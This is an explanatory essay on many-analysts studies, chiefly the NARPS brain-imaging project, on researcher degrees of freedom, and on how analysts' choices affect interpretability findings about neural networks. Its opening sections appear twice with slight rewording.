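# Many-analysts studies of brain imaging and the effect of analysts' choices on interpretability findings

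## What it means for an analysis to be flexible

In a many-analysts study, several independent teams use the same data to answer the same question, each with its own analysis. The best-known example in brain imaging is the 2020 Neuroimaging Analysis Replication and Prediction Study (NARPS), in which seventy teams tested nine hypotheses on one set of brain scans and often disagreed. Since all the teams had the same scans, the disagreement had to come from how they analyzed them.

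A similar worry applies to interpretability, the study of how an artificial neural network turns an input into an output. A finding in this field, for example that a certain part of a language model carries out a certain task, also depends on a long series of choices, and another competent researcher might not have found the same thing in the same model. Psychologists and brain researchers have worked on this kind of problem for longer, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from them.

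### From a scan to a claim about a brain region

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly. When nerve cells become more active, blood flow and oxygen use around them change, which alters the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal that the scanner records. The scanner takes an image every few seconds. Each image is made up of voxels, blocks of tissue a few millimetres wide, so the raw data for one person are a time series for each voxel. *Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging for Imaging Neural Activity in the Human Brain* reports that the response to a brief stimulus lasts about 15 seconds, long enough for the responses to successive events to overlap.

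Researchers still argue over how faithfully the BOLD signal tracks neural activity. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, reported voxels where the signal and the tissue's oxygen use moved in opposite directions, and they regard this as a challenge to the standard interpretation. But analysts who agree on what the signal means can still disagree about how to analyze the data.

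The scan data first go through preprocessing. The scanner collects each image slice by slice, so slice-timing correction shifts the slices to a common moment. Motion correction realigns the images to account for head movement, and spatial normalisation warps each brain onto a shared template to account for differences in shape. Smoothing replaces each voxel's value with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, which suppresses noise but blurs detail. Temporal filtering removes slow drifts. *Data-driven techniques for translational neuroscience and personalized neuro-health* (2026) lists further steps, including distortion correction.

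The analyst then fits a statistical model to each person's data, one voxel at a time. In its simplest form the model is a linear regression:

y(t) = β · x(t) + nuisance terms + noise

Here y(t) is the voxel's signal over time, and x(t) is the signal expected if the voxel responds to the task. The analyst builds x(t) from the timing of the task and an assumed shape for the blood response. The nuisance terms usually include estimates of head movement. The analyst's main interest is β, the strength of the voxel's response. *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* calls this voxel-by-voxel approach the gold standard of fMRI research but also points out its limitations.

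The analyst then runs a group test at each voxel to check whether the average of all participants' β values differs from zero. *Sound Localization Training and Induced Brain Plasticity*, for instance, used t-tests of this kind across six people to find regions that responded reliably to sound. The result is a statistical map, a brain image that gives each voxel a test statistic.

Analysts use a threshold to turn the map into a yes-or-no answer. They usually apply it to the p-value, the probability of a statistic at least as extreme as the one observed if the voxel does not respond at all. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. This works badly for brain maps, which can contain as many as 100,000 voxels (*Random threshold for linear model selection, revisited*, 2010). If none of them responded to the task, about 5,000 would still pass. Analysts therefore correct for multiple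 comparisons, in practice by using a stricter threshold, and then check whether any voxels in the hypothesized region still pass.

A pipeline is one complete sequence of steps and settings, from raw data to conclusion. *fMRI* (2018), a review of analysis methods, describes a consensus on the most important kinds of preprocessing and wide adoption of standard software. Settings still vary between studies. In *Cash, Card or Smartphone*, a study of payment methods, the researchers left their images unsmoothed to preserve spatial resolution. The smoothing kernel, whose width determines how far the averaging extends, was 5 mm wide in *Dynamic modulation of the processing of unpredicted technical errors*, 8 mm in *Brain neuromarkers predict self- and other-related mentalizing* and 9 mm in *White matter microstructure contributes to age-related declines in task-induced deactivation*.

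Thresholds vary too. *Treatment-Associated Neuroplastic Changes in People with Stroke-Associated Ataxia* used corrected thresholds of 0.001 for one analysis and 0.05 for another. *A neurophysiological approach to the distinction between motor and cognitive skills* used 0.005 without correction, on the grounds that the work was exploratory. At that threshold, about 500 voxels in a map of 100,000 unresponsive ones would pass by chance. All these studies had different aims and data, so some of the variation is probably justified. Still, a researcher with new scans could find a precedent for any of these settings.

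### One honest analysis can still mislead

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for such choices in collecting, analysing and reporting data, where a competent researcher could defensibly have chosen otherwise. For example, psychologists usually discard implausibly fast or slow reaction times, but the cut-offs varied across roughly 30 articles from one journal. "Too fast" might mean below 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, and the cut-off for "too slow" ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. "None of these decisions is necessarily incorrect", they wrote, so a researcher can justify whichever one produces a result.

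To measure the harm, they simulated experiments with no real effect. A computer drew groups of 20 observations from the same normal distribution 15,000 times, so every significant difference was a false positive. A single fixed test produces a false positive 5% of the time. Being able to choose between two correlated outcome measures, or their average, raised the rate to 9.5%. Adding ten observations per group whenever the first test was not significant gave 7.7% alone. When the analyst had both options, and could also adjust for gender and drop one of three experimental conditions, the rate reached 60.7%.

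The simulated analyst tries everything and succeeds if anything works. Few researchers recognise themselves in that picture, and Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that they do not need to. Write y for the data, T for the test statistic and φ for the whole bundle of analysis choices. Gelman and Loken separate four procedures:

- A unique test, T(y), with no choices to make.
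- A test fixed in advance, T(y; φ), where the researcher settles φ before seeing the data.
- A data-dependent test, T(y; φ(y)). The researcher runs only one, but would have run a different one had the data come out differently.
- Fishing, T(y; φ₁), T(y; φ₂) and so on, where the researcher runs many tests and reports the best.

Critics claim that data-dependent tests are common. Researchers who hear this criticism think they are being accused of fishing, truthfully answer that they ran only one analysis, and assume that the criticism therefore doesn't apply to them.

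An analyst who runs only one statistical test can still have an inflated false-positive rate. Gelman and Loken imagine a study of whether the political framing of a mathematics test affects Democrats and Republicans differently. Suppose the framing has no effect on anybody. The analyst notices that the pattern in the data is stronger among men, recalls that men are supposedly more ideological, and tests only the men, at the 5% level. Had the pattern been stronger among women, the analyst could have tested them instead, citing a theory that women are more sensitive to context. The one test therefore comes out significant whenever either group's would have, so with two groups of equal size the false-positive rate is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. With ten such groups it would be about 40%.

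Gelman and Loken argue that anyone who relies on a p-value has to consider what the researchers would have done with data they never saw, because a p-value already concerns data that did not occur. They grant that judging a study this way seems unfair. I find their argument convincing for p-values in general, but weaker as a criticism of a particular study, because nobody can observe the analyses that did not happen.

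## What it means for an analysis to be flexible

A many-analysts study gives several independent teams the same data and the same question, and each team chooses how to analyze the data. The best-known example in brain imaging is the Neuroimaging Analysis Replication and Prediction Study (NARPS, 2020), in which seventy teams tested nine hypotheses on one set of brain scans and often disagreed. Since every team had the same scans, the disagreement had to come from differences in their analyses.

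A similar worry applies to interpretability, the study of what happens inside an artificial neural network when it turns an input into an output. A finding in this field, such as the claim that a certain part of a language model carries out a certain task, also depends on a long series of choices. This raises the question of whether another competent researcher would have found the same thing in the same model. Psychologists and brain researchers have worked on that kind of question for longer, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

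### From a scan to a claim about a brain region

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly. When nerve cells in a patch of tissue become more active, blood flow and oxygen use there change, which alters the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal that the scanner records. The scanner takes an image every few seconds. Each image consists of voxels, blocks of tissue a few millimetres wide, so the raw data for one person are a time series for each voxel. The signal is also slow. *Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging for Imaging Neural Activity in the Human Brain* reports that the response to a brief stimulus lasts about 15 seconds, long enough for the responses to successive events to overlap.

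Researchers still debate how well this signal tracks neural activity. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, reported voxels where the signal and the tissue's oxygen use changed in opposite directions, which they regard as a challenge to the standard interpretation. But even analysts who agree on what the signal means can disagree about how to analyze the data.

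The data first go through preprocessing. The scanner collects each image slice by slice, so slice-timing correction shifts the slices to a common moment. People move their heads, so motion correction realigns the images. Brains differ in shape, so spatial normalisation warps each one onto a shared template. Smoothing replaces each voxel's value with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, which suppresses noise but blurs detail. Temporal filtering removes slow drifts. *Data-driven techniques for translational neuroscience and personalized neuro-health* (2026) lists further steps, including distortion correction.

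The analyst then fits a statistical model to each person's data, one voxel at a time. In its simplest form the model is a linear regression:

y(t) = β · x(t) + nuisance terms + noise

Here y(t) is the voxel's signal over time, and x(t) is the signal expected if the voxel responds to the task. The analyst builds x(t) from the timing of the task and an assumed shape for the blood response. The nuisance terms often include estimates of head movement. The quantity of interest is β, the strength of the voxel's response. *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* calls this voxel-by-voxel approach the gold standard of fMRI research but also points out its limitations.

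The analyst then runs a group test, which takes the β values of all participants at each voxel and tests whether their average differs from zero. *Sound Localization Training and Induced Brain Plasticity*, for instance, used voxel-by-voxel t-tests across six people to find regions that responded reliably. The result is a statistical map, a brain image with a test statistic for each voxel.

Analysts apply a threshold to the map to get a yes-or-no answer. The threshold is usually set on the p-value, the probability of a statistic at least as extreme as the one observed if the voxel does not respond at all. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. This produces too many false positives in brain maps, which can contain as many as 100,000 voxels (*Random threshold for linear model selection, revisited*, 2010). If none of them responded to the task, about 5,000 would still pass.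 Analysts therefore correct for multiple comparisons, in practice by using a stricter threshold, and then check whether any voxels in the region named by the hypothesis still pass.

A pipeline is one complete sequence of steps and settings, from raw data to conclusion. *fMRI* (2018), a review of analysis methods, describes a consensus on the most important kinds of preprocessing and wide adoption of standard software. Researchers agree less on settings, such as the width of the smoothing kernel, which determines how far the averaging reaches. *Cash, Card or Smartphone*, a study of payment methods, left its images unsmoothed to keep the spatial resolution. The kernel was 5 mm wide in *Dynamic modulation of the processing of unpredicted technical errors*, 8 mm in *Brain neuromarkers predict self- and other-related mentalizing* and 9 mm in *White matter microstructure contributes to age-related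 declines in task-induced deactivation*.

Thresholds also vary. *Treatment-Associated Neuroplastic Changes in People with Stroke-Associated Ataxia* used a corrected threshold of 0.001 for one analysis and a corrected 0.05 for another. *A neurophysiological approach to the distinction between motor and cognitive skills* used 0.005 without correction because the work was exploratory. At that threshold, about 500 voxels in a map of 100,000 unresponsive ones would pass by chance. All these studies had different aims and data, so some of the variation is probably justified. Still, a researcher with new scans could find a precedent for any of these settings.

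### How one honest analysis can mislead

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) called such choices researcher degrees of freedom. These are choices in collecting, analysing and reporting data that a competent researcher could defensibly have made differently. Their smallest example is about reaction times, where psychologists usually discard implausibly fast or slow responses. In roughly 30 articles from one journal, the cut-offs for "too fast" included 100, 150, 200 and 300 milliseconds, and those for "too slow" ranged from 1,000 to 5,000. "None of these decisions is necessarily incorrect", they wrote, so a researcher can justify whichever one produces a result.

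To see how much harm this does, they simulated 15,000 experiments in which every group of 20 observations came from the same normal distribution, so any significant difference was a false positive. A single fixed test produces one 5% of the time. An analyst who could pick between two correlated outcome measures, or their average, found one 9.5% of the time. Adding ten observations per group when the first test found no significant difference raised the rate to 7.7%. When the analyst could do both, and could also adjust for gender or drop one of three experimental conditions, the rate reached 60.7%.

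The simulated analyst tries everything and succeeds if anything works. Few researchers recognise themselves in that picture, and Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that the problem arises without any such behaviour. Write y for the data, T for the test statistic and φ for the whole bundle of analysis choices. Gelman and Loken separate four procedures:

- A unique test, T(y), with no choices to make.
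- A test fixed in advance, T(y; φ), where the researcher settles φ before seeing the data.
- A data-dependent test, T(y; φ(y)). The researcher runs only one, but would have run a different one had the data come out differently.
- Fishing, T(y; φ₁), T(y; φ₂) and so on, where the researcher runs many tests and reports the best.

"The Garden of Forking Paths" argues that researchers often run data-dependent tests, meaning tests they would have chosen differently had the data been different. Researchers who hear this criticism take it as an accusation of fishing, or trying many analyses until one gives the result they want. They truthfully answer that they ran only one analysis and assume this settles the matter, but the choice of that one analysis can still have depended on the data.

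Running only one statistical test doesn't keep the false-positive rate at 5% if the data influence which test the analyst runs. Gelman and Loken imagine a study of whether the political framing of a mathematics test affects Democrats and Republicans differently. Suppose the framing has no effect on anybody. The analyst notices that the pattern in the data is stronger among men, recalls a theory that men are more ideological, and tests the men. Had the pattern been stronger among women, the analyst could have cited a theory that women are more sensitive to context and tested the women instead. The analyst runs one test at the 5% level, but it comes out significant whenever either group's test would have. With two groups of equal size, the false-positive rate is therefore 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. With ten such groups, it would be 40%.

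Gelman and Loken judge a study partly by what the researchers would have done with data they never saw. They grant that this might seem unfair, but reply that a p-value already concerns data that did not occur, so anyone who relies on one has to consider how those data would have been analyzed. This argument is hard to resist as a point about p-values but weaker as a criticism of a particular study, because nobody can observe the analyses that did not happen. One of their main cases is a study by Beall and Tracy, who reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. Gelman and Loken infer that the analysis depended on the data partly because Beall and Tracy had no preregistered plan, and partly because Durante and colleagues had made different choices in a very similar study in the same journal and year. This evidence is circumstantial, though good of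 its kind. Gelman and Loken would not expect a huge problem in studies with large effects, large samples and little measurement error.

Preregistration means fixing and time-stamping the analysis plan before anyone sees the results, so the choice of test does not depend on the data. This removes the problem just described, but two teams can still each preregister a sensible plan, follow it exactly on the same data and reach different answers. Neither team has searched for a favourable result, and each p-value is valid for its own test. A reader who sees only one of the two papers cannot tell that another sensible plan gave a different answer.

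### Why two analyses of the same data differ

Not every disagreement between analysts comes from a defensible choice, and the causes call for different responses.

A choice has defensible alternatives when competent people make it differently. Beall and Tracy defined peak fertility as days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle, while Durante and colleagues used days 7 to 14. Neither is a mistake to correct, so one can only run the analysis both ways and see whether the result holds. But the line between a defensible choice and a mistake is not always clear. Gelman and Loken point out that a health website gives days 10 to 17 as the most fertile, so a critic could call both windows wrong. Beall and Tracy answered that theirs was standard practice in their field.

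An error is a step that the analyst could not defend, for instance because it breaks the analyst's own rule. Beall and Tracy meant to include only women who were more than five days away from the onset of menstruation. In their second sample, 9 of the 24 women did not meet that criterion, but the analysis included them. Errors need fixing, and the spread they add to a set of results reflects carelessness, not flexibility.

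Selective reporting hides part of an analysis without changing it. Simmons and colleagues demonstrated this with a real experiment. They reported that 20 students had listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or a control song, and that the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger according to their birth dates (p = 0.040, after adjusting for their fathers' ages). These numbers were accurate, but the full report has 34 students, a third song, ten other measurements and a significance check after about every ten participants. Without the adjustment for fathers' ages, the p-value was 0.33. Full disclosure solves this problem because a reader who saw all of these details would not believe the result.

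A change of question is the hardest of these to notice. Petersen and colleagues measured men's upper-body strength by arm circumference and found no overall link with opposition to economic redistribution, but the link was stronger among men of high socioeconomic status. Whether stronger men oppose redistribution more is a different question from whether that link depends on status, and the answer can be no to the first and yes to the second. Two teams testing the same headline hypothesis could give those answers and appear to contradict each other, so the question needs to be stated more exactly. Gelman and Loken trace the problem to "a one-to-many mapping from scientific to statistical hypotheses".

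A count of the teams' yes and no answers combines all these causes unless someone sorts them afterward.

### Sampling analysts or listing analyses

In a multiverse analysis, a single team tests how much one finding depends on the choice of analysis settings. The team lists the options it considers defensible, runs the whole set and reports all the results. The smoothing settings above (none, 5, 8 and 9 mm) and the thresholds (corrected 0.001, corrected 0.05 and uncorrected 0.005) already make 4 × 3 = 12 combinations, and three more two-way choices would bring the number to 96. Each combination is called a specification. Because the team can change one setting while keeping the others fixed, it can tell which setting changed the result. However, the analysis covers only the options that one team thought of, and it tends to count every specification equally, including combinations that hardly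 anyone would use.

A many-analysts study samples the analyses people actually run. It can turn up pipelines that no single team would have listed, and popular choices appear more often than unusual ones, so the spread of answers is closer to what a reader would find in the literature. But the sample depends on who volunteers, and two teams' pipelines may differ in twenty places at once, which makes it hard to trace a disagreement to its cause. The sample also includes errors and analyses that answer a different question, whereas a carefully built multiverse contains only defensible alternatives.

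Neither design can tell anyone which answer is true. All the pipelines may share a flaw, and an unpopular one may be right.

### The inside of a neural network as data

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes it through a stack of layers. At each layer the model holds a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers, and the intermediate ones that the layer computes on the way, are the activations. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, liken the main stream of activations to a shared memory, because each layer adds to what is already there without wiping it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update, leaving out some rescaling, as

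new activations = old activations + attention output + MLP output

where attention moves information between tokens and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at each token separately. Since the contributions add up, a researcher can pick out one component's share and examine it, or take it away.

Researchers can read every number inside a neural network exactly and at any moment, which they can't do with a brain scan. But the numbers aren't labeled with what they represent. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so reading them one by one is of limited use. Interpretability researchers have developed several ways around this.

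A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that is said to carry out a behaviour. Some researchers look for the circuit behind a capability, which they define through a dataset of prompts, while others trace how the model arrived at its answer to a single prompt. Researchers often check a circuit by ablation, which means replacing a component's activity with another value and seeing how the output changes. They also often measure faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit, run on its own, reproduces the full model's behaviour.

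A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that researchers train on the model's activations. It learns to rewrite them as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and researchers hope that each feature will stand for one recognisable concept. Before training, they choose the number of features in the dictionary, which is called the dictionary size.

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a layer's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present at that layer, but Sawant and Krejčí stress that this doesn't show that the model uses it.

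A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to make it refuse more or fewer requests.

Each of these methods has a pipeline, as fMRI does. For example, to support the claim that a model represents whether a statement is true somewhere in its middle layers, a researcher writes a set of true and false statements, chooses a layer and a token position, records the activations, trains a probe, picks a measure of success and decides what score is high enough. For a claim about a circuit, a researcher also chooses prompts, a replacement value for ablation, a metric for the change in output, and a threshold below which a component is excluded from the circuit. Another researcher could reasonably have chosen differently at each step. Barez and colleagues list sensitivity to modelling assumptions as one of the limitations of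 such work.

Interpretability analyses can also depend on the data. Sawant and Krejčí describe the usual procedure as a cycle in which researchers decompose the network into parts, describe what the parts do and validate the description. If the validation fails, they revise the parts or the assumptions and repeat the process. This is sensible as exploration, but it is also what Gelman and Loken write as φ(y), an analysis whose form depends on the data. A validation that succeeds after such revisions is weaker evidence than one that succeeds on the first attempt. Interpretability researchers can address this problem more easily than psychologists can. They can write new prompts and run the finished analysis on them, often in an afternoon, whereas a brain researcher would have to recruit and scan new people.

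Disagreement between teams is harder to interpret when they study a network. Two teams that give opposite answers to the same yes-or-no question about a brain region cannot both be right, but several descriptions of a network may be true at once. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal. Researchers have found a direction in the activations that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but this does not show that the direction is the only structure involved, or that it captures everything the model does when it refuses. Two teams could find different directions that both steer refusal.

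## How NARPS was run and what the seventy teams reported

The organisers of NARPS asked every team the same yes-or-no questions about single brain regions. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) wanted to know how much ordinary laboratories' conclusions differ when the data are the same, and whether researchers in the field could predict the answers.

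### The gambling task

Participants in the scanner accepted or rejected gambles that each offered an even chance of winning one amount of money or losing another. People typically reject such gambles unless the possible gain is at least twice the possible loss, a tendency known as loss aversion.

*fMRI data of mixed gambles* (Botvinik-Nezer, Iwanir and colleagues, 2019) describes a disagreement about where loss aversion comes from. Tom and colleagues reported in 2007 that activity in many brain regions rose with the possible gain and fell with the possible loss. They found no region where activity rose with the possible loss, and concluded that a single system values both but reacts more steeply to losses. De Martino and colleagues then studied two people with damage to the amygdala, a region linked to negative emotion, and found that neither was loss averse, which suggested that negative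 emotion does play a part. Russell Poldrack, who co-wrote the 2007 study, and Colin Camerer, who co-wrote the one on amygdala damage, were both NARPS organisers.

The two studies had also used different gambles, so NARPS ran both versions of the task:

- In the equal-indifference version, gains ran from 10 to 40 Israeli shekels and losses from 5 to 20. Someone who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains would accept about half of these gambles.
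- In the equal-range version, gains and losses both ran from 5 to 20 shekels.

Either way, there were 16 possible gains and 16 possible losses. Each person saw all 256 combinations, in four runs of 64, and had four seconds to respond to each. Participants received 20 shekels (about five dollars) at the start. At the end, the experimenters picked one gamble at random and played it for real money if the person had accepted it.

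The organisers excluded 11 of the 119 people who finished the experiment. Five made choices that did not clearly depend on both gains and losses, and four missed more than a tenth of the trials in at least one run. The organisers had preregistered both criteria. They excluded the other two people because the preprocessing software failed on their data. That left 108 people, 54 for each version.

Some participants with questionable data stayed in the dataset. One seems to have mixed up the accept and reject buttons, and another moved so much that Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues excluded that person from their own check of the scans. Each analysis team had to decide how to handle such participants.

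### The nine hypotheses

Each hypothesis specified a brain region, an effect and a group of participants. The effects were all parametric, meaning they concerned how activity changes with the amount of money at stake. In the regression model, x(t) scales with the size of the possible gain or loss, and β is positive if the region becomes more active as that amount grows.

- Hypotheses 1 and 2 were that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region low in the middle of the frontal lobe, rises with the possible gain. Hypothesis 1 was about the equal-indifference group and hypothesis 2 about the equal-range group.
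- Hypotheses 3 and 4 were the same claims about the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that earlier studies had also linked to gains.
- Hypotheses 5 and 6 were that activity in the vmPFC falls as the possible loss grows, again in the equal-indifference and equal-range groups respectively.
- Hypotheses 7 and 8 were that activity in the amygdala rises with the possible loss, in the same two groups.
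- Hypothesis 9 was that the amygdala responds more strongly to losses in the equal-range group than in the equal-indifference group.

Hypotheses 5 and 6 follow from the idea of a single valuation system, while 7 and 8 fit the idea that losses engage negative emotion. The nine hypotheses are not independent. Hypotheses 1 and 3 concern the same effect in the same people, so a team could test both with one statistical map, and the same is true of 2 and 4.

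### What the teams received and returned

The organisers recruited teams of up to three people, mainly through Twitter and Facebook and at the 2018 meeting of the Society for Neuroeconomics. Ninety-seven teams registered, 82 signed an agreement not to discuss their results with anyone, and 70 submitted by the deadline of 15 March 2019. Those 70 had 180 members, including 62 principal investigators and 53 graduate students. All but one team had published fMRI research before.

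Every team received the raw scans and a version that the organisers had preprocessed with fMRIPrep, a standard software package. About half of the teams chose to use the preprocessed version. Teams had up to 100 days to analyze the data. The organisers kept the instructions as short as possible to see how laboratories work without direction. They asked each team to analyze the data as it normally would and decide by its own criteria whether the data supported each hypothesis. The only firm requirement was to correct for multiple comparisons across the whole brain, not just within the region named in the hypothesis.

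For each hypothesis, a team returned:

- a yes or no;
- a rating from 1 to 10 of its confidence in that answer;
- a rating from 1 to 10 of how similar it expected its result to be to the other teams' results;
- two statistical maps, one thresholded and one not.

Each team also wrote a detailed report of its methods and uploaded its maps to NeuroVault, a public archive of brain maps. Some teams uploaded more than they had to. For example, the collection from the team code-named T54A also contains the group-level estimates behind its test statistics.

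In return, team members became co-authors of the paper whatever they found. Researchers usually find it easier to publish a significant result, but these teams had no such reason to look for one. In the supplement, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues argue that the variation in NARPS therefore probably reflects standard methods and some errors. They leave open how much results would vary among researchers who need a positive one.

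The teams were volunteers, and Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues concede that supporters of open science may have been more eager to join. They argue that the teams had no overall bias towards yes or no, because almost all of them rejected some hypotheses and most affirmed another. That is a fair argument against a bias in one direction, but volunteers could still be more careful than the average laboratory, or more adventurous in their methods.

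### The answers

No two teams used the same pipeline. The table gives their answers, with the counts worked out from the published fractions.

| Hypothesis | Region | Effect | Group | Yes answers (of 70) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | vmPFC | rises with gains | equal indifference | 26 | 37.1% |
| 2 | vmPFC | rises with gains | equal range | 15 | 21.4% |
| 3 | ventral striatum | rises with gains | equal indifference | 16 | 22.9% |
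| 4 | ventral striatum | rises with gains | equal range | 23 | 32.9% |
| 5 | vmPFC | falls with losses | equal indifference | 59 | 84.3% |
| 6 | vmPFC | falls with losses | equal range | 23 | 32.9% |
| 7 | amygdala | rises with losses | equal indifference | 4 | 5.7% |
| 8 | amygdala | rises with losses | equal range | 4 | 5.7% |
| 9 | amygdala | stronger response to losses | equal range compared with equal indifference | 4 | 5.7% |

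Hypothesis 5 was the only one that most teams supported. Nearly all teams answered no to the three hypotheses about the amygdala. On each of the other five, most teams answered no, but between 21.4% and 37.1% answered yes. Answering no meant only that a team had found no significant activity in the region, not that it had shown the effect to be absent.

At least four teams answered yes to each of the nine hypotheses, so a researcher who wanted to confirm any one of them could have used a pipeline that one of those teams had chosen in good faith.

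The teams' answers also bear on the original dispute. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues count four main claims in the 2007 study: yes to hypotheses 1, 3 and 5, and no to hypothesis 7. Most teams agreed with the study on 5 and 7 but not on 1 and 3. The share of teams answering yes fell from 84.3% on hypothesis 5 to 32.9% on hypothesis 6, which differs only in the group of participants. This suggests that the earlier studies may have disagreed partly because they used different gambles. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues urge caution here because they did not design NARPS to replicate earlier findings.

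The teams did not seem to realise how much they disagreed. Each team rated how similar it expected its result to be to the other teams' results, and the median rating was 7 or 8 out of 10 for every hypothesis. It was 7 for hypothesis 1, on which the teams split 26 to 44. Their confidence was a somewhat better guide to agreement, as teams tended to be more confident about the hypotheses on which they agreed more (a rank correlation of 0.69 across the nine hypotheses).

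Three teams withdrew a total of five yes answers after the project had ended. One team withdrew three of these, and it had also ignored the instruction to correct across the whole brain. The organisers kept the original answers because the prediction markets had paid out on them.

Outside researchers mostly took NARPS as a warning. John Ioannidis, an epidemiologist known for his work on unreliable research, told Williams it was "a landmark study" (*Research Teams Reach Different Results From Same Brain-Scan Data*). But *Go Figure*, a paper on how neuroscientists present brain images, argues that people cite NARPS almost entirely for the teams' disagreement, although their unthresholded maps were much more alike than their answers suggest.

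### Two measures of disagreement

The main summary statistic in the NARPS paper is the distance from consensus, the share of teams whose answer differs from the majority's. If k of n teams answer yes, this distance is the smaller of k/n and (n − k)/n. It can't exceed 50%, because a larger group would be the majority.

The minority on hypothesis 1 was the 26 teams that said yes, and on hypothesis 5 it was the 11 that said no. Across the nine hypotheses, the minorities contained 26, 15, 16, 23, 11, 23, 4, 4 and 4 teams, for a total of 126 of the 630 answers, or 20%. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues report the same average and describe it as midway between complete consistency and completely random results.

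How close the 20% figure is to random depends on what random means. If every team had tossed a coin, the share differing from the majority would have been a little under 50%. But only 174 of the teams' 630 answers, or 27.6%, were yes. If the teams had ignored the hypotheses and said yes at random at that rate, about 28% would have differed from the majority, which is not far above 20%. I think the low rate of yes answers is partly a kind of agreement in itself, but the 20% figure is still hard to judge without knowing how often the teams said yes.

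A reader of the literature may care more about something else, namely how likely it is that two laboratories would contradict each other. This is the pairwise disagreement rate, the probability that two different pipelines, drawn at random, lead to different conclusions. In NARPS each team contributed one pipeline. There are n(n − 1)/2 ways to pick two of n teams, and k(n − k) of those pairs consist of one team that said yes and one that said no. Dividing the second number by the first gives

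pairwise disagreement rate = 2k(n − k) / (n(n − 1))

Seventy teams form 2,415 pairs. On hypothesis 1, 26 teams gave one answer and 44 gave the other, so 26 × 44 = 1,144 pairs disagree, or 47.4%. The disagreement rates for hypotheses 2 to 6 are 34.2%, 35.8%, 44.8%, 26.9% and 44.8%, and the rate for each of the three amygdala hypotheses is 10.9%. The average over all nine hypotheses is 29.6%. The NARPS paper does not give this average, which comes from applying the formula to the counts in the table.

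This measure also has a maximum of about 50%, because with only two possible answers, any two teams that disagree with a third must agree with each other. If k of n teams give one answer, k(n − k) pairs disagree, and that number is largest when the teams split evenly. For 70 teams, an even split gives 35 × 35 = 1,225 disagreeing pairs, or 50.7% of all pairs. The maximum is slightly above 50% because a team can't be paired with itself, and the excess shrinks as the number of teams grows. A rate of 30% is therefore well over half of the maximum.

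The pairwise rate is higher than the distance from consensus unless the teams agree completely, and the gap matters most when the minority is small. Only 5.7% of teams dissented on hypothesis 7, but each dissenter disagrees with all 66 teams in the majority, so the pairwise rate is almost double that. At an even split, the two measures are nearly equal.

Both averages also depend on which hypotheses the organisers chose. Without the three amygdala hypotheses, the distance from consensus would be 27% and the pairwise rate 39%. Removing only the answers that teams later withdrew makes almost no difference, giving 19.8% and 29.6%.

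### Betting on the results

In a prediction market, people trade shares whose value depends on an outcome nobody knows yet, so the price reflects what the traders jointly expect. The NARPS organisers opened two such markets in May 2019, about a month and a half after the teams had submitted. One, for members of the analysis teams, had 83 active traders, who knew their own team's answers but not anyone else's. The other had 65 active traders from outside the teams.

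Each trader received 100 tokens, worth 50 dollars, to spend on shares in the nine hypotheses. After the markets closed, a share paid out the fraction of teams that had said yes. A share in hypothesis 1 therefore paid 0.371 tokens, and anyone who had bought it for more lost money. Traders could also bet that the fraction would be lower than the price. An automated market maker sold the shares, starting at 0.50 and adjusting the price after each trade by the rule

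p = e^(s/b) / (e^(s/b) + 1)

where s is the number of shares sold minus the number that traders had bet against. The constant b determines how far a single trade moves the price. The organisers set it to 100, so a trader who spent ten tokens could push a price from 0.50 to about 0.55.

| Hypothesis | Actual share of yes answers | Final price, team members | Final price, outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
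| 1 | 0.371 | 0.814 | 0.727 |
| 2 | 0.214 | 0.753 | 0.730 |
| 3 | 0.229 | 0.743 | 0.881 |
| 4 | 0.329 | 0.789 | 0.882 |
| 5 | 0.843 | 0.952 | 0.686 |
| 6 | 0.329 | 0.805 | 0.685 |
| 7 | 0.057 | 0.073 | 0.563 |
| 8 | 0.057 | 0.274 | 0.584 |
| 9 | 0.057 | 0.188 | 0.476 |

Both groups expected far too many yes answers. The average final price was 0.599 among team members and 0.690 among outsiders, while the actual share of yes answers averaged 0.276. Team members' prices were too high on all nine hypotheses, and outsiders' prices were too high on all but hypothesis 5. Traders raised most prices from the starting price of 0.50 when they should have lowered them, so the starting price does not explain the overestimates.

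Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues found that, for every hypothesis except the fifth, the traders' own teams had reported a positive result slightly less often than the seventy teams as a whole, so the high prices can't be explained by traders coming mainly from teams with positive results. Self-rated expertise in brain imaging or decision science made no detectable difference to how much a trader earned. Prices also tended to move further from the true values over the days of trading, although a market is supposed to bring them closer.

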